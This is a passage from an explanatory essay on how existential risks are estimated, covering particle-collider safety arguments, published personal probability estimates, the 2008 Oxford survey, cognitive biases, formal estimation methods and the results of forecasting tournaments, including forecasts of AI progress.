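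The problem of speed also applied to black holes, since one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a few of those made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first gave several independent reasons to expect such black holes to decay almost instantly. They then argued that a stable one would usually carry an electric charge, so matter inside the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm so far.

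Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then considered the remaining case, black holes that were both stable and neutral, although known physics offers no consistent way to produce them. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and how fast they would grow depends on the distance at which those dimensions begin to affect gravity. If that distance is below 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do the Earth serious harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside dense white dwarfs and neutron stars and destroyed them, yet astronomers know of such stars that are more than a billion years old. Together the two ranges cover every possible distance, so no dangerous case remains.

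### When the argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano put no number on the risk, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so sure of a long physical argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound, while readers want to know the overall probability, which includes the chance that the argument is wrong.

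Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument and, if there is one, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is 1,000 times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same doubts would have barely changed it.

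Ord and colleagues separated three places where a flaw can hide:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and got 15.
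- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

They also cited an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

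1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is vastly larger than the risk the calculation was meant to exclude.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for confidence that the chance was that low, and wanted a wider group of experts to study the question. CERN switched the machine on in September 2008 without waiting for such a study.

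The weak point in this reasoning is that nobody knows the chance of disaster given a flaw. One in 1,000 may be too high, because a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, but only leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe without the proof. Suppose that the four conditions for a strangelet disaster are independent and each has a 1% chance of being true. The chance of all four is 10⁻⁸. If the cosmic-ray argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, this adds only 10⁻¹¹ to the total, which would barely change a report's figure of one in a billion. The formula shows that a safety case also has to include the chance of disaster if its main argument fails, but it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

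Ord and colleagues also answered the objection that no argument can ever be free of doubt. They replied that independent arguments reduce the doubt quickly, and they praised Giddings and Mangano for supplying several. Three independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing, have a one in a billion chance of all failing. But arguments about the same physics are rarely independent. For example, black holes lose their charge by a process much like Hawking radiation, so if one of these didn't occur, the other might not either. If the three arguments share an assumption that has a one in 100,000 chance of being false, their combined chance of failure can't be lower than that.

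Another worry was that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example is

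0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or 100 times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues' best example of a flawed safety argument was the one for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its reviewers had ignored the selection effect. If Thomas is right, the argument did not have this flaw. Either way, some capable specialists were wrong about whether survival is evidence, and nobody noticed for years. Ord and colleagues were warning about this kind of mistake.

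In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had recommended that one group make the case for safety and another try to refute it. Ord and colleagues recommended the same, and suggested having other people repeat the calculations from scratch. Neither safety review followed this model. Wilczek was reviewing a danger that he had raised and dismissed himself, and all five members of the 2008 LHC group were physicists, four of them from CERN.

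### Hazards without a past

RHIC began operating in 2000 and the LHC in 2008. Neither has harmed the Earth, but that record can't rule out a small risk. A machine with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would have a 98% chance of running for 20 years without one. The case for the accelerators' safety still depends on physics and on cosmic rays, because only natural collisions have happened often enough to rule out risks that small.

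Most of the dangers that worried the founders of existential risk studies have no such natural counterpart. Cosmic ray collisions provide no evidence about the safety of self-copying machines, and we know of no planet where a superintelligence has been built. Tegmark and Bostrom stated that their limit does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restricted theirs to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Neither limit covers a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

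The formula for survival shows how little a short record can prove. For 200,000 years of natural hazards, the ten-to-one limit is one in 87,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so the same test gives

2.3 ÷ 81 ≈ 2.8% a year

By this test, humanity's survival since then is therefore compatible with an annual risk of extinction from nuclear war as high as one in 35. For a weapon that nobody has built, t is zero, so the chance of having survived it so far is e⁰, or 1, however dangerous it may turn out to be.

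Some hazards are partly natural. Air travel can now spread a new disease that would once have stayed in one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. The limit on natural extinction risk still gives a rough check on claims about these hazards. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease at one in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it could have been before, or at least 870 times on the strictest limit.

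Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also used the limit for a comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in human extinction, the risk that year was at least

⅓ × 0.001 ≈ one in 3,000

which is more than four times the highest natural risk they considered credible. They concluded that people now face more danger from their own inventions than from nature. The natural half of that comparison comes from a long record, while the other half comes from a president's guess and an assumed figure for how often a nuclear war would kill everyone.

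## Personal estimates, known biases and surveys

The best-known probabilities in existential risk studies were personal judgements, like Kennedy's figure for the chance of war. A researcher studied the dangers and then named a figure.

### Leslie, Rees and Bostrom

Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the chance that humanity would die out within 500 years at 40%. He had first been inclined to say about 5%, but raised this after considering the dangers in the light of the doomsday argument. The change multiplied the odds of extinction by about 13, from 1:19 to 2:3. A choice between totals of 200 billion and 100 trillion people ever born would have multiplied them by 500 and given 96%, so Leslie applied the argument at far less than full strength. In his book of the same year, he was a little more hopeful. Its reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Apocalypse sooner or later*) was relieved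 to find the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", and noted that Leslie had chosen not to combine the probabilities of the separate risks.

Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Beard and colleagues class this as an opinion without clear reasoning behind it, offered as a scientist's warning. They also treat it as an estimate of human extinction, but people could survive the collapse of civilisation, so Rees could consistently put the chance of extinction well below 50%.

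Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, and his definition covers permanent stagnation as well as extinction.

Two later figures often appear beside these. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year to decide how much to discount the future. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, from *The Precipice*, covers the next hundred years.

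| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% to 40% | Review of hazards, adjusted for the doomsday argument |
| Rees | Fall of present civilisation | Until 2100 | 50% or more | Personal judgement |
| Bostrom | Any existential disaster | None stated | At least 25% | Personal judgement of direct and indirect evidence |
| Stern Review | Human extinction | One year | 0.1% | Assumption for setting a discount rate |
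| Ord | Any existential catastrophe | 100 years | One in six | Personal judgement of the main hazards |

These figures are closer together in some places, and further apart in others, than they look. If the risk is constant, the chance of extinction per century is

- for Leslie's lower figure: 1 − 0.7^(1/5) ≈ 7%
- for Leslie's higher figure: 1 − 0.6^(1/5) ≈ 10%
- for the Stern Review: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

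Leslie's gloomy conclusion therefore roughly matches an economist's technical assumption. If Rees's even odds applied to every century, civilisation would have a 3% chance of surviving five of them. However, few of these writers expected the risk to stay constant, and Bostrom's figure has no stated period, so it can't be converted to other timescales.

### From nanotechnology to asteroids

Bostrom also listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability:

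1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. Shutdown of the simulation we live in
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom left supervolcanoes, exploding stars and the loss of biodiversity off his ranked list of existential risks because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone. The list has no numbers, so readers can't tell by how much nanotechnology came first. Some of the order is hard to defend. Physics disasters rank above natural disease, although Bostrom wrote that the known examples seem impossible on the best current theories. He included them mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, one of which might pose a more realistic danger.

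Bostrom thought human activities were far more dangerous than nature, partly because humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Earlier in the same paper, he had warned against inferring resilience from survival. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, that warning was mistaken, and Bostrom was justified in treating humanity's long survival as evidence that natural hazards are less dangerous.

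He reached 25% by weighing the direct evidence about particular technologies together with the indirect arguments. He wrote that the indirect arguments "add important constraints" but that he had no room to give the details, so readers can't tell whether the list of hazards alone would have led him to, say, 10% or 40%.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

A survey at least replaces one person's opinion with many. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll taken at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers.

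| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
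| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Dividing the extinction figure by the one for a billion deaths gives a rough idea of which disasters participants thought would leave survivors. The ratio is 1% for natural pandemics, 10% for nuclear war, 50% for nanotechnology weapons and 100% for AI, which suggests that participants typically expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. These are ratios of medians, so they need not match what any one participant believed.

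The separate extinction risks combine to about 16% if the causes are independent and the figure for all wars includes nuclear war. That leaves about three percentage points for everything else, such as the totalitarian world governments, climate disasters and unknown threats that participants added.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also expected several biases, including unpacking bias (giving an event a higher probability after seeing a list of the ways it could happen) and the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind).

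The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and people who think such disasters are very unlikely have less reason to go. Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts and said they did not necessarily represent experts in general. The report does not include the number of respondents.

Opinions about which technologies posed the greatest existential risk kept changing. Superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list in 2002 and level with nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 survey. In 2020 Ord ranked it first, estimating a one in ten chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Superintelligence rose in the rankings because researchers had developed the arguments about AI further and seen the technology improve while work on nanotechnology assemblers stalled, not because of any AI disaster.

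### Good stories and boring ones

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both tried to identify biases that might distort researchers' judgement. Bostrom suggested a "good-story bias", in which people who learn what a realistic future looks like from films and novels overestimate dangers that make good entertainment. A film can show heroes fighting off an army of robots, but one in which everyone suddenly dies without warning would have little plot. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias should shift probability towards duller disasters and might raise the total probability of disaster.

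The correction is difficult to apply because nobody has measured the bias. The correction also counts against the first item on his list, in which a malicious person releases machines that eat the biosphere, because that scenario would make a better film than a long decline in soil quality.

Bostrom found the wider research on risk perception ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, and 94% of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, which suggests that people are too optimistic about themselves. But many psychologists believed that the public overestimates dramatic dangers, such as plane crashes. Bostrom warned that even firm evidence about personal risks would not easily apply to human extinction.

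### Why details make a forecast sound likelier

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gathered a much longer list of errors from experimental psychology. One is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They then ranked several statements about her, and 89% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

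P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Money did not cure the mistake. In another experiment, 125 students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most of them, 65%, chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green. Starting from any given roll, the chances are

- red-green-red-red-red: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) ≈ 0.82%
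- with a green in front: 0.82% × (2/3) ≈ 0.55%

The longer sequence looks more like a mostly green die, but it can only come up if the shorter one does too.

Professional forecasters made the same error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations, and its estimates were significantly higher. The invasion made the story easier to believe, even though it was another event that had to happen.

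Yudkowsky applied this to detailed accounts of how humanity might end, and to detailed reassurances that it won't. If a story needs seven things to happen and each is 90% likely, its probability is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

People tend to guess too high. They make the opposite mistake about alternatives. If there are seven independent dangers and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

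1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

and people tend to guess too low. Extinction could come about in many ways, so Yudkowsky's argument implies that people may take a single vivid scenario too seriously and the total risk not seriously enough. This pulls against the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom worried about, which would make a long list of dangers raise the total too much. Neither effect comes with a correction factor, so a researcher who knows about both still can't tell whether 19% should go up or down.

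### Two thousand birds

Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were:

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
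| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Psychologists call this scope neglect. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and the picture stays the same however many birds there are. Something similar happens with human lives. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the annual number of deaths raised what people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

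Scope neglect may help explain why people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy one city can calmly discuss the end of humanity. It supports Bostrom's complaint that existential risks receive too little attention, but it is not evidence that any of his probability estimates is too low. It also can't settle how much future generations matter, which is an ethical question.

### Experts who are too sure

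Overconfidence is a more direct problem for anyone who estimates a probability. In one study, people answered a total of 1,000 factual questions by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a well-tested model, the real odds are probably closer to 20 to one.

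He included himself. He had once given a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and by 2008 he thought this was "complete gibberish". AI's rapid progress towards the end of that period doesn't show that he had good grounds for such a narrow range. He had also once worried more about engineered viruses than nanotechnology, and not at all about AI, from which he expected the greatest benefits. He reversed this order after studying the problems in detail. He thought his hopes for AI had made it feel safe, an error to watch for in a field founded by technological enthusiasts.

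Learning about a bias helps only a little. After feedback and a long explanation of overconfidence, volunteers reduced the share of correct answers that fell outside their 98% confidence ranges from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%. Other experiments found that telling people to ignore hindsight had no significant effect. Yudkowsky also warned that a clever person can use this research to dismiss every unwelcome conclusion, since some bias will always seem to fit. He recommended finding an opponent's factual errors before looking for biases. There were no experiments on how people think about extinction itself for him to cite.

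### What the reviewers found

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the published estimates of human extinction risk used a rigorous method. They compared seven methods researchers might use instead and recommended combining them.

The simplest of these methods is to think carefully and give an overall figure, much as Rees did. A better version lists separate threats and gives each a probability, so that other people can change one entry without discarding the rest. In a third method, a person states only how much each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction. For example, human adaptability might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to dying out, with the other 60% assigned to neither. Beard and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had yet to use methods like these well, although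 the methods involve little more than writing down one's reasoning.

Their own review covered 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. That included every source on AI, which many researchers in the field consider the greatest threat. Beard and colleagues judged each method by four criteria:

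- **Rigour:** how well it uses the limited evidence and a range of expertise.
- **Uncertainty:** whether it measures doubt and helps to correct bias.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
- **Utility:** whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
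| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
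| Giving some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal judgements too. Prediction markets also have a particular problem with extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on it.

Combining a survey's medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 10%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

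### One model, two answers

A formal model doesn't remove the need for judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on more transmissible flu viruses would cause a pandemic, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the other by Ron Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then gets past the safeguards and spreads. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

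Two estimates can differ by a factor of about ten million without any error in the multiplication if they differ by a factor of about 3,200 at each of the two steps. Fouchier argued that safety standards had risen, so records of past accidents overstated the present danger. Researchers using the model must each decide how much weight to give this argument.

Beard and colleagues also complained that researchers keep repeating weak numbers when better ones exist. For instance, many volcanologists think one widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is too pessimistic. The reviewers suspected that authors hide their doubts to protect their reputations, because a precise figure sounds more credible than a wide range. They recommended following the UN's climate panel, which states how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident its scientists are in that judgement.

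### Fault trees and expert panels

Engineers use fault trees to find out how a complicated system might fail. They start with the failure and work backwards, joining its causes with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where all are necessary. An accidental nuclear war might require a serious false alarm and a decision to launch before anyone discovers the mistake. The alarm could come from a faulty sensor or a human error. With made-up annual chances of 2% and 3% for these causes, and a 1% chance of a launch after an alarm, the calculation is

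- alarm: 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 5%
- war: 5% × 1% = 0.05% a year

The tree also shows where people could intervene, for example by giving leaders more time to check a warning. Its weakness is that it treats the parts as independent. Suppose that one year in ten brings an international crisis, when the chance of an alarm is 14% and the chance of a launch after one is 5.5%, and that in calm years the chances are 4% and 0.5%. The averages are still 5% and 1%, but the chance of war is

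0.1 × 0.14 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.005 ≈ 0.095% a year

or nearly twice as high. A Bayesian network can include links of this kind, which is why it scores better on rigour. But someone has to supply a probability for every link.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to study accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard (2018) reported in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that the study's 90% range for the annual probability ran from 0.001% to 7%, which over a century becomes 0.1% to more than 99.9%. They argued that an upper limit this high is itself a reason to pay attention, though policymakers may conclude that nobody knows enough to act. They also warned against using an estimate outside the setting it was produced for. For example, an assumption good enough for choosing a discount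 rate may be useless for dividing a budget between hazards.

Where no model is available, researchers can at least question experts more carefully. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, experts give their answers and reasons separately. An organiser circulates an anonymous summary, those with extreme views have to justify them, and everyone may revise their answer in another round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, though people may still move towards the group's view to avoid trouble. Beard and colleagues thought researchers should use methods like this much more, especially for AI.

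The way experts are questioned can change their answers. David Manheim, for example, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and they disputed whether it could ever happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, then asked what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to accept that it was possible, and their answers agreed reasonably well. They still refused to let him quote them, because they thought even discussing the subject could damage their reputations.

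### Severity and cost

Baum replied to the review in 2020. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he pointed out that the probability of a war or an eruption is only half of the answer. The other half is the probability that it would be severe enough:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough, given the event)

In the Oxford survey, the median estimates were a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people and a 1% chance that they would cause human extinction. Together, these imply about a one in 30 chance of extinction if nuclear wars kill at least a million people. Baum noted that most of the studies in the review estimate only the probability of nuclear war, so they don't give the probability of an existential catastrophe. That also depends on how likely a war is to cause one, and estimating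 this requires research on what survivors could do afterwards, including whether they could grow food and rebuild.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated best for results were the hardest to use. The extra effort may not be worthwhile if the answer won't change a decision. A precaution with no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and officials are often more interested in how a disaster might unfold than in its probability. This is a good argument for cheap, harmless precautions, but it helps less with expensive ones, where people have to decide what else to give up. The reviewers accepted the trade-off between quality and effort but replied that researchers could improve on current practice without much extra work.

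### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They discussed the questions in teams and competed for prizes. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to agree.

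The experts and superforecasters did not agree. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki gives 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Both groups' estimates of overall extinction risk were well below the 19% in the 2008 survey, though that survey asked different people under different conditions.

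By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat assuming that the trend would continue.

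Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both also overestimated green technology, and there the experts did worse:

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
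| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, tonnes a year | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change as much as special insight.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It didn't, because the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This isn't surprising, since most of the questions about disasters concerned events that did not happen. If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, three quiet years favour the second by only

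0.9999³ ÷ 0.99³ ≈ 1.03

to one. Both were right to expect nothing, although one thinks the danger is a hundred times greater. The missing correlation is therefore no reason to think the low estimates or the high ones are correct.

### Faster AI, same question

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a large survey in December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd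 had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Some groups predicted AI progress fairly accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% correct answers, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, but underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd observed that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by this date. These included people who had misjudged what AI could do.

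The record gives superforecasters a reason to reconsider their views on AI, but it bears on only part of an extinction estimate. Suppose that in 2022 one of them gave a 75% chance that AI far more capable than people would arrive by 2100, and a 0.5% chance that it would then kill everyone. Together these imply about a 0.38% chance of extinction. If recent progress convinces this forecaster that such AI is certain to arrive, the estimate rises only to 0.5%. To reach the experts' 3%, the forecaster must also raise the chance that such AI would kill everyone from 0.5% to 3%. Faster progress may justify some increase, because it leaves less time to make the technology safe, but scores on mathematics tests can't show how large that increase should be.
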